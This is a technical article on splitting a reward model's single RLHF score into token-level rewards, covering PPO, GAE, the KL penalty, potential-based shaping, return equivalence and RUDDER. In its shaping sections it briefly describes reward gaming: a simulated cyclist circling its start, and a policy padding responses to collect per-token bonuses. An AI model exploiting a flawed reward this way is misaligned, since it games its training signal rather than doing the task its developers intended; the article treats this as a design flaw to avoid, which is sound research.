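# Redistributing a reward model's score across the tokens of a response

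## One score for a whole response, and the idea of splitting it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Annotators compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and researchers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied it to general instructions.

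A reward model gives a single score to a whole response. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so a response of a few hundred tokens involves a few hundred choices, and the single score has to be used to determine which of them to encourage in training. Redistribution methods split the score into a reward for each token. The main published schemes are ABC, which bases the split on the reward model's attention weights, RED, which uses the reward model's scores for successive portions of the response, and SCAR, which uses Shapley values from game theory.

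### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Assigning a reward to a token requires treating each token as a decision. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind ABC, does this with a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning. The prompt is x, and the response y has T tokens, y_1 to y_T. The state s_t is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens generated so far, y_1 to y_{t−1}. The action is the next token, y_t. The policy is the language model with weights θ, written π_θ(y_t | s_t), which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability in that state. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old prefix plus the chosen token. An episode stops when the policy produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

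The state has to be the whole prefix because the last token alone leaves out history that affects what should come next. Conveniently, the transitions between states are deterministic, which is not true of most reinforcement learning problems. In a robot task, for example, randomness in the environment can make a good action fail. Here, once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness comes from sampling tokens from the policy.

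The return is the sum of the rewards over a response. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, but in RLHF γ is normally 1. Stiennon and colleagues used this value, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives it as typical. With a smaller γ, a reward that arrives only at the end would count for little at tokens far from it. At γ = 0.99, a score 500 tokens away would count for less than one per cent of its value.

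A coarser description treats the whole response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls its set-up a bandit environment, which presents a prompt, takes a response, gives a reward and ends the episode. With only one action, there is nothing to split the reward across. Every redistribution method therefore depends on the token-level description, which allows feedback on single tokens.

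### Where the score comes from

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model already fine-tuned on summaries, to which they added a linear layer that outputs one number. Call that number R(x,y). The training data consist of pairs in which an annotator preferred response y_w to response y_l. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

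P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp R(x,y_w) / [exp R(x,y_w) + exp R(x,y_l)] = σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts an even split among annotators. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of 3 points to 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)) over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other.

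The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The data therefore don't determine the zero point, and engineers choose it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. This choice matters little in ordinary RLHF, but it matters more when the score is divided among tokens, because it changes the amount to be divided and can change its sign.

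The score is also a rough measurement, and even a perfect division of it across tokens would carry over its errors. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the summarization work, trained reward models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. These models scored the annotator's preferred summary higher in roughly 63% to 69% of validation pairs. Human annotators also disagree with one another, and those for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time.

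The reward model gives one score at the end of a response because annotators compare complete responses and never mark the words that decided their choice, so the data has no labels for individual tokens. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the training loss applies only to the number that the network outputs at the end-of-sequence token. The same linear layer can produce a number at every earlier position, but training never fits those numbers to anything. These earlier numbers, called non-valid in the paper, were almost always negative. In one printed example, the outputs start at −4.87, stay between about −4 and −7 for much of the summary, and reach 0.65 only at the end-of-sequence token.

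The standard arrangement, the terminal reward, therefore pays R(x,y) at token T and zero at every other token.

### The algorithm that learns from the score

Most work on redistribution uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for control problems such as simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of RLHF, the current policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse.

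The value of a prefix is the average future return if the policy continues from there. The advantage of a token measures how much better than expected it is, and equals the average return after choosing that token minus the value of the prefix before it. The true values are unknown, so PPO trains another network, the critic V, to predict them by minimizing squared error against the observed returns. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic separate weights from the policy and initialized it from the reward model.

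An estimate of the advantage then has to combine the critic's predictions with the rewards. The usual estimator is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It begins with the critic's error at a single step,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward for token t. This is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. GAE adds up the present error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by γλ per token:

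Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^(T−t)δ_T

The value after the last token is zero. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the error at token t, so it has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate equals the return from token t onward minus V(s_t). This introduces no bias, however poor the critic, but includes the noise from everything after token t. A common setting in RLHF is λ = 0.95.

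The advantage then sets the direction and size of the update. Let ρ_t be the probability of token y_t under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)

with ε typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, pushing it further earns nothing. The clip lets the algorithm take several optimization steps on one batch without wrecking the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the 2017 paper reports an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty.

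RLHF adds one more term. A policy free to chase the score would drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores mean little. Each token therefore carries a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. With the terminal reward, the full token reward is

r_t = −β log[π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)], plus R(x,y) if t = T

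Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the supervised model from which reinforcement learning starts, and β sets the strength of the penalty, typically 0.05. A token lowers the reward if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and raises it if the probability is lower. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term both keeps the policy near familiar text and discourages it from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

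Standard RLHF does give every token a reward, through the KL penalty. But as Chan and colleagues point out, that penalty contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score. The score itself, which is the only part of the reward that reflects human preference, is added at the last token, T.

### The credit assignment problem

Working out which decisions produced a delayed result is called the credit assignment problem, a term that goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. In a language model, the decisions are tokens. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Was Walt Disney the original creator of Mickey Mouse?" and a response that begins "Yes" and then restates the claim in a full sentence. The reward model gives the response 0.8. The terminal reward assigns all 0.8 to the end-of-sequence token and nothing to "Yes", although "Yes" already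 answers the question.

With γ = 1, the return from the first token onward includes the whole 0.8, and with λ = 1 the advantage of "Yes" reflects it in full. The same is true of every other token. A clumsy phrase in a good response is therefore reinforced as much as the phrase that made the response good, and only an average over many responses separates them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues noted that in policy gradient methods, the class that includes PPO, the noise grows with the length of the episode because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions.

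The critic is meant to help here. If its prediction jumps after "Yes", the error δ_t at that token is large, and GAE assigns credit there before any score arrives. A perfect critic would solve the problem because it would give each token's true advantage, which is what credit should measure. The true advantage is the difference between the average final score after this token and the average after the policy's usual choice, given the same prefix. Real critics are imperfect, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the quality of their token-level predictions as a matter of debate. The case for redistribution depends largely on how inaccurate those predictions are.

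A model can still learn from a terminal reward. InstructGPT learned from one score per response, and annotators preferred its largest model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. Proponents of splitting the score mostly claim that it makes learning more efficient. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute slow convergence, noisy gradients and unstable training to a single late reward, and say it may also lead to a worse final policy. These problems should grow with the length of the response. The summaries of 2020 had at most 48 tokens, whereas Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at around 500. Reasoning models write far more, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging about 23,000 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, though the reward for such models usually comes from checking the final answer and not from a reward model.

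One remedy is to pay annotators to mark good and bad passages, which works but is expensive. Despite this and other attempts at denser feedback, RLHF still usually uses a single score for the final response, according to *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026).

### Splitting the score

Redistribution needs no new labels because it derives token rewards from the response's existing score, R(x,y). Each scheme uses a rule to give token t a share of that score, positive or negative. PPO then receives these shares instead of a reward that is zero at every token except the last.

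ABC, RED and SCAR all allow a compromise between the two arrangements. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the part of the token reward that comes from the reward model is

r_t = α · (split reward for token t) + (1 − α) · (terminal reward for token t)

and the KL penalty applies on top, as before. At α = 0 this is ordinary RLHF. At α = 1 the lump sum at the end disappears and only the shares remain. If the shares add up to R(x,y), the return from the reward model is R(x,y) for every α. Chan and colleagues adopted the mixture partly for this reason: their first formula added the shares on top of the terminal reward, which inflates the total. Li and colleagues report that α = 1 works well in most cases, and that a lower value sometimes makes training more stable.

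The simplest rule is uniform splitting, which ignores the text and gives each of the T tokens R(x,y)/T. Each token in a 50-token response with a score of 5 gets 0.1. The policy gets feedback at every step, but the feedback is the same for every token in the response. Uniform splitting is therefore a useful control for schemes that claim to find the important tokens. If such a scheme doesn't beat it, the benefit came from spreading the reward out, not from where the reward went. Some papers use "uniform" slightly differently. In *ARCA* (2026), the weight 1/T multiplies an advantage computed for the whole response, and there are no token rewards.

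A two-word response is enough to show how the more discriminating rules differ. Suppose the prompt asks what a film was like and the policy answers "not bad". Each word counts as one token, so T = 2, and the end-of-sequence token can be left aside. An imagined reward model gives these scores:

| Text given to the reward model as the response | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| bad | −2 |
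| not bad | +1 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer "not bad" to "bad" about 95% of the time. The terminal reward assigns 0 to "not" and +1 to "bad" because "bad" comes last. The scores of the single words are no better as a guide, since they add up to −2 while the whole response scores +1. The 3-point difference comes from combining the two words, so any rule for splitting the score has to specify which of them gets the credit.

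## When added or moved rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Every rule for splitting a score changes the rewards that the policy receives, and the policy can learn unwanted behaviour from the new rewards. Klassen (2016) describes a well-known case in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

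Two general results identify reward changes that don't change the best policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return. Potential-based shaping concerns rewards added to the existing ones, and return equivalence concerns rewards moved from one token to another.

### Potential-based shaping

The paper that Klassen's slides present, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), starts from a function Φ that gives every state a number, its potential. The designer may choose any such function, and then adds to the reward at each step

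F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

A step to a state of higher potential adds a reward, and the step back down subtracts about as much, or exactly as much when γ = 1. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the added rewards if and only if it is optimal without them.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of states leading to a goal worth 100 points, where each step loses 1 point. One step forward and one step back therefore lose 2 points. A bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps away from it, turns that loss into a gain of 1, so going back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. If the bonus comes instead from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the step back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points again.

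The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. In text generation, s_1 is the prompt x and s_{T+1} is the prompt with the finished response. With γ = 1 the sum is

[Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + [Φ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … + [Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_1)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. With a discount, the same cancellation leaves γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_1). If the potential of a finished response is zero, the new return is the old return minus Φ(x). The policy doesn't choose the prompt, so this subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged.

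From any token t onward, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_t), which depends on the prefix but not on the next token. The expected return after each possible next token therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best next token stays the best at every prefix. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) conclude that true advantages don't change, and that a policy that falls 0.1 points short of the best under the new rewards also falls 0.1 points short under the old ones. According to the same notes, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975.

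### The potential of a finished response

The 1999 theorem covers processes that run forever or end in a single absorbing state. A language model's episodes can end in as many ways as there are responses, so the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) depends on what the policy wrote. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which this reverses the best choice. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other to an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. The second action is better, but with γ = 1, shaping makes the first worth 1,000 and the second 110. Shaping favors the worse action for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

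The same kind of error occurs in text generation when every token earns a bonus of 0.1, which corresponds to the potential Φ = 0.1 × (number of tokens so far). With the bonuses, a 50-token response with a score of 5 has a return of 10, while an 80-token response with a score of 4 has a return of 12, so the policy learns to write the longer, worse response. The policy can't loop, because a prefix only grows, but it can still collect extra bonuses by padding the response.

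Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, and his 2017 paper shows why this doesn't work. In the token-bonus example, the cancellation would remove 0.1 from each response and leave returns of 9.9 and 11.9. Setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes the problem. The shaping reward on the last token then subtracts the total bonus from the earlier tokens, 4.9 points for the short response and 7.9 for the long one, and the returns go back to 5 and 4.

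With γ = 1, the terminal potential can be any constant, since it adds the same amount to every return. With γ below 1, it must be zero, because a nonzero constant c adds γ^T c, which varies with the response's length T. This condition also applies to responses that hit the length limit. Grześ points out that any state where an episode stops is terminal for that episode, even if other episodes continue past it.

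### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the problem. Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping* that for every shaping reward that is not potential-based, there is some decision process in which it changes the best policy. The result therefore applies when a designer wants a guarantee without knowing how actions lead from one state to another. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even if the guarantee has to hold for a much smaller set of possible dynamics. More changes are safe for a single known task, and Skalse and colleagues (2022) characterised the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

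In text generation, each token is appended to the prefix, so only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix. One can therefore take any extra token reward that depends on the tokens so far, add it up along that sequence, and call the running total Φ. With γ = 1, the extra reward for each token is exactly the change in Φ. Every prefix credit is thus a potential difference, including the harmful bonus of 0.1 per token, so having this form does not make a credit safe. The condition on the final state must also hold, which means that the extra rewards must add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt.

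### Return equivalence

Return equivalence makes this total the whole argument. Let G(x,y) be the return of response y, with γ = 1. The expected return of a policy on prompt x is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) G(x,y)

where the sum runs over all complete responses. If a new scheme gives every complete response the same return as before, each term in the sum is the same, and so is J(π) for every policy. The best policy stays the best, and the ranking of all the others stays the same too. Li and colleagues rely on a version of this argument from RUDDER, a 2019 method for learning from delayed rewards.

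The argument doesn't depend on a potential function or on how a scheme computes its shares. Uniform splitting leaves the best policy unchanged, even though no one can calculate a token's share before knowing the response's length and score. A random split would also leave it unchanged, as long as the shares added up to the score.

The argument needs γ = 1. With a discount, a reward counts for more the earlier it comes, so moving rewards earlier changes the discounted return even when their sum stays the same.

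The best policy also stays the same when returns shift by an amount that depends only on the prompt. RED's shares add up to the reward model's score for the response minus its score for the prompt alone, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is not strictly return-equivalent to the terminal reward. But the subtracted score is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how policies compare. An offset that grows with response length could change which policy is best.

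Return equivalence is weaker than potential-based shaping in that it compares complete responses, whereas PPO judges a token by the rewards from that token onward. With prefix credit, this makes no difference because the rewards for earlier tokens are fixed by the time the policy chooses token t, so the remaining return is the full return minus a known amount. With whole-response credit, later tokens can change the rewards of tokens already written, so the return from token t onward can rank the possible next tokens wrongly even when the full return is correct. ABC and SCAR both compute their credit from the finished response, so equal totals do not guarantee that PPO will rank tokens correctly with either method.

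### Rewards that depend on history

The same problem arises in research on exploration in games and simulated mazes. Designers add bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on where the agent has been and often on a second network that changes during training, whereas the potential in the original theorem depends only on the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the potential depend on the sequence of all states visited so far and claims the same guarantee. This extension adds little for a language model, since the prefix already contains everything written so far in the response.

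A more general condition comes from Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. They allow the potential to depend on anything, including earlier training episodes, and write Φ_t for its value just before token t. In the notation used here, the best policy stays the same if, for every t,

the expected value of γ^(T+1−t) Φ_{T+1} − Φ_t does not depend on the choice of y_t

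The expression is what remains of the extra rewards after they telescope. The condition holds if the final potential is zero and Φ_t depends only on the prefix. It also holds in a case that earlier work had excluded, where both terms depend on the choice but the dependence cancels.

One method uses this freedom to add ordinary bonuses without changing the best policy. It adds the bonuses as usual until the last step, then deducts their total, adjusted for discounting. A more general version can deduct each bonus at any later step, as long as it does so exactly once. Both versions require bonuses to be future-agnostic, meaning that a bonus can't depend on actions taken after it. When the agent chooses an action, the deduction for earlier bonuses is then already fixed, and any later bonus will be canceled by its own deduction. Most exploration bonuses meet this requirement, but empowerment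 doesn't, because it values a state by how much influence the agent's later actions could have. Whole-response credit doesn't meet it either, because it depends on later tokens by construction.

A method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 for turning arbitrary rewards into potential-based ones contains an error that comes from ignoring the direction of time. As Forbes and colleagues recount, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method guarantees an optimal choice only for the first action of an episode, and that later actions can be suboptimal under the original reward. Behboudian's group proposed instead reducing the weight on the added reward to zero before training ends. The counterpart for a split score would be to lower α to 0 during training, so that the last updates use only the terminal reward.

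Even the broader condition isn't necessary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that some additions that leave the best policy unchanged can't be written in potential-based form. The best policy stays the same as long as optimal actions remain optimal and suboptimal ones remain suboptimal. For example, adding a point to the response that already scores highest changes the returns but not which response is best. It is hard to know the best response in advance, so the paper's method has to rely on critics' estimates to decide when to correct a bonus.

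### With the KL penalty

The results so far assume that the policy only maximises return, so the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response. RLHF also penalises departures from the reference model, and this penalty alters which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token penalties add up to −β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. For each prompt, training therefore maximises

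Σ_y π(y|x) { R(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] }

which is the token-by-token objective of Cao and colleagues written for whole responses. The solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for R(x,y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)]

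The first term doesn't involve π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

An offset that depends only on the prompt multiplies every exp(R/β) by the same factor, and Z(x) absorbs it. This is the ground on which Li and colleagues defend RED's missing prompt score, citing work by Rafailov and colleagues. Doubling every score is different. It gives exp(2R/β), which is the same as exp(R/(β/2)), so the policy behaves as if β were half as large. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, that B scores 2 points more than A, and that β = 1:

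| Change | Best probability of B |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Add 5 to both scores | 45% |
| Double both scores | 86% |
| Halve β | 86% |

Chan and colleagues argue that multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not affect the optimal policy, but this is true of the plain return and not of the objective with a KL penalty. Their first formula for ABC doubles the total score, which has the same effect as halving β. The mixture with weight α avoids this. Anyone comparing a redistribution method with ordinary RLHF should check whether the method changes the total score, since an apparent gain in reward could come from a weaker penalty.

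Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged when the objective includes a KL penalty. The penalty depends on the policy, so it isn't the fixed reward that the 1999 theorem assumes, but the shaping terms still telescope and change the objective by −Φ(x) for every policy, provided the final potential is zero. With the penalty, π* depends on the score differences between all responses, so two reward schemes with the same β have the same optimum if and only if their returns differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding a point to the response that is already best, which is harmless without the penalty, would make the policy write that response more often than the original score warrants.

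### The optimum and the path to it

If two schemes give every policy the same expected return up to a constant, the true gradient of that return is the same under both. An algorithm that calculated the gradient exactly would follow the same path under either scheme. Any gain or loss from a safe redistribution must therefore come from how real training departs from the exact gradient, for example through noise from a limited number of sampled responses or errors in the critic.

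Potential-based rewards can greatly speed up or slow down learning. Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials shortened it substantially. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because every state then has a value of zero under the new rewards and the learner has no long-term consequences left to work out. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at the potential. This suggests that shaping works by giving the learner an initial guess, which can be wrong. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, even though the best policy stays the same.

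The deduction at the end of an episode can mislead the agent. Forbes and colleagues note that if the bonuses are always positive, the agent receives a steady series of them followed by one very large deduction, and may at first learn that states near the end are bad. It eventually unlearns this, but training takes longer. To prevent this, they subtract the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

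Forbes and colleagues ran a harder test in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. They tried three existing methods that are guaranteed to preserve the optimum, including their own earlier ones. None did better than the unmodified exploration bonus, which has no such guarantee. The paper's new method, which also preserves the optimum, did improve on that bonus. The game differs from RLHF, where every response gets a score, but the result suggests that proving a method preserves the optimum does not show that it will train a model well.

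In RLHF, the best policy is also far from the starting policy. At the typical β of 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by e^20, or about 485 million. If the reference model writes a response once in a million attempts, and a common response scores a point less, the best policy would favour the rare one by almost 500 to 1. A run with a limited number of updates is unlikely to reach that policy, so the policy it produces depends heavily on how the token rewards shape the updates.

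## Return decomposition from RUDDER to language models

If many redistributions leave the best policy unchanged, we still need to know which one makes that policy easiest to learn. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) worked out the ideal token rewards and how to approximate them by training a network to predict the return. They called this return decomposition. Their experiments used small artificial tasks and Atari games, but several methods for language models build on their theory.

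### Why delay slows learning

Let Q(s_t, a_t) be the average return when an agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then follows its policy. If the only reward comes at the end, every Q-value is a forecast of that reward. Temporal-difference learning, which corresponds to λ = 0 in GAE, corrects each forecast using the next one, so information about the reward moves back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates this method needs to correct its initial error grows exponentially with the delay before the reward. Monte Carlo learning, which corresponds to λ = 1, has no such error but is noisy.

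RUDDER illustrates the noise with a watch repairer who must decide whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The repairer knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and delivery. Bad weather makes some deliveries expensive regardless of brand, and this noise obscures the costs that depend on the brand. A model trained on past deliveries can learn how much bad weather adds to the cost and attribute that amount to the weather, which leaves a less noisy estimate for the brand.

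### Rewarding changes in the prediction

RUDDER does the same for a sequence of actions. It trains an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, on completed episodes. At every step, the LSTM predicts the final return from what has happened so far. Let g_t be its prediction after step t, with g_0 = 0. The reward for step t is the change in the prediction:

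r_t = g_t − g_{t−1}

These rewards add up to the last prediction, g_T, which may differ from the actual return R. RUDDER therefore adds a reward of R − g_T at the end. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 2, 2, 5 and 4, and the actual return is 5. The step rewards are 2, 0, 3 and −1, and the correction of 1 brings their total from 4 to 5. Without the correction, errors in the LSTM's predictions would change the return and could change the best policy.

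The network must predict the return at the right moment. In a game that displays the score, it could read the return off the last screen, which would put all the credit at the end again. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and they prevent it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps. They also chose a recurrent network because its prediction tends to stay constant until it stores something new. If a network makes a fresh prediction at each step, its predictions are more likely to fluctuate, and each fluctuation becomes a spurious reward.

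They considered two other ways to divide the prediction, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace a network's output back to its inputs. Both use information from later in the sequence to credit an earlier step. The researchers expected this to make the rewards noisier, so they used differences between consecutive predictions, which give prefix credit rather than whole-response credit.

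### The optimal redistribution

A Markov decision process requires rewards to depend only on the current state and action, but a redistributed reward can also depend on earlier events that the current state doesn't record. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define a sequence-Markov decision process (SDP), in which the policy and the transitions depend only on the current state, but the reward can depend on other parts of the sequence. Two SDPs are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if every complete episode also has the same expected return in both. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that return-equivalent SDPs have the same optimal policies, by the argument already given for text.

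A redistribution is optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero:

E[r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … + r_T | s_t, a_t] = 0 for every t < T

A second theorem says what such rewards must be. Among redistributions whose reward depends only on the present and previous states and actions, the condition holds exactly when the expected reward at each step is

Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

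where the Q-values belong to the original problem with the delayed reward. Each step then receives the whole change in the outlook as soon as it happens, and there is nothing left to expect. To compare two actions, the learner only has to average the rewards that immediately follow them. Nothing has to travel back from the end of the episode, and the luck of later steps stays with those steps. The true advantages are the same as before.

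For a language model, the formula reduces to something familiar. Write v(s) for the true value of a prefix under the current policy. Adding token y_t to s_t always gives s_{t+1}, so Q(s_t, y_t) = v(s_{t+1}) and Q(s_{t−1}, y_{t−1}) = v(s_t). The optimal reward for a token is therefore

v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

which is the token's true advantage. (The first token also receives v(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt.) An optimal redistribution would thus supply exactly what a perfect critic would. RUDDER doesn't remove the need to estimate values, but it gives the job to a network that learns from completed episodes by regression. The estimate also has a limited life, because v depends on the policy. When the policy changes, the optimal rewards change too, so RUDDER keeps updating its LSTM during training.

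The theory doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say such a guarantee is difficult to prove because learning can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal.

### RUDDER's experiments

One of the artificial tasks, called The Choice, is a simplified version of the watch problem. The agent chooses + or − at the start, and its later actions have no effect. It then moves at random between charged and neutral states. Each visit to a charged state raises the final return after + and lowers it after −, and a fixed offset cancels this effect on average. The only lasting difference is a bonus for choosing +, which the agent has to detect through the noise. These are the average numbers of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed:

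| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Q-learning is a temporal-difference method. A longer delay made both alternatives much slower but hardly affected RUDDER. However, the task suits RUDDER well because each charged visit changes the return by a fixed amount, so the LSTM only has to learn to count visits. Predicting how a word will affect a reader's judgment is much harder.

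A second task compared RUDDER with potential-based shaping, using potentials derived from RUDDER's own predictions. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes and the shaping methods needed between 36,000 and 210,000. The paper left Monte Carlo learning out of the comparison, though it acknowledges that Monte Carlo solves this task very quickly. It attributes the slowness of shaping to the original reward staying at the end of the episode. In text generation, this difference disappears if the potential is Φ = g for unfinished responses and zero for finished ones. The reward at the last token is then R − g_{T−1}, which equals RUDDER's last step reward plus its correction, and the two schemes differ only by a constant for each prompt.

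The results on 52 Atari games were less striking. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO with GAE, and the combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and more slowly on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. They report the clearest gains on games with long delays, such as *Bowling*.

As a safeguard, the Atari version also computes one set of advantages from the original rewards and another from the redistributed ones, then mixes them according to how well the LSTM predicted the final return. If the prediction error exceeds 20% of its maximum, the redistributed advantages get no weight. This weight is similar to the mixing weight α, but it adjusts automatically and applies to advantages instead of rewards. The authors also warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

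### Decomposing the return by regression

A more direct approach is to learn a reward function r̂(s,a) whose values add up to the return. Least-squares return decomposition does this by minimising the average of

(R − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t))²

over past episodes. Each update needs r̂ at every step of an episode, which is expensive when episodes are long. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead pick K of the T steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply the sum by T/K to estimate the total.

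This shortcut has a useful side effect. The random choice of steps adds noise to the estimate, and the squared error penalises the noise. Ren and colleagues proved that the new loss equals the old one plus

T² · (variance of r̂ within the episode) · (1/K) · [1 − (K−1)/(T−1)]

The extra term penalises rewards that vary from step to step. It is strongest at K = 1 and vanishes at K = T. At K = 1, if all episodes have the same length, the best r̂ for a step is the average of R/T over the episodes that contain it. This is a form of uniform splitting, although it gives more credit to steps that tend to occur in successful episodes. With the paper's usual settings of K = 64 and T = 1,000, the last two factors multiply to about 0.015, compared with 1 at K = 1.

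Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, giving the sum of the usual step rewards only at the end of each episode. It generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER and uniform splitting. A version without the variance penalty did worse on most tasks. Many different sets of step rewards can fit the same few returns, and the penalty helps choose among them.

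In these tasks the return was a sum of step rewards, as the method assumes, but a reward model's score is not. If the state is the whole prefix, token rewards can always be chosen to add up to the score, for example by putting it all on the last token, so the assumption doesn't determine where the credit belongs. Averaging across episodes doesn't help much either, because long prefixes rarely recur.

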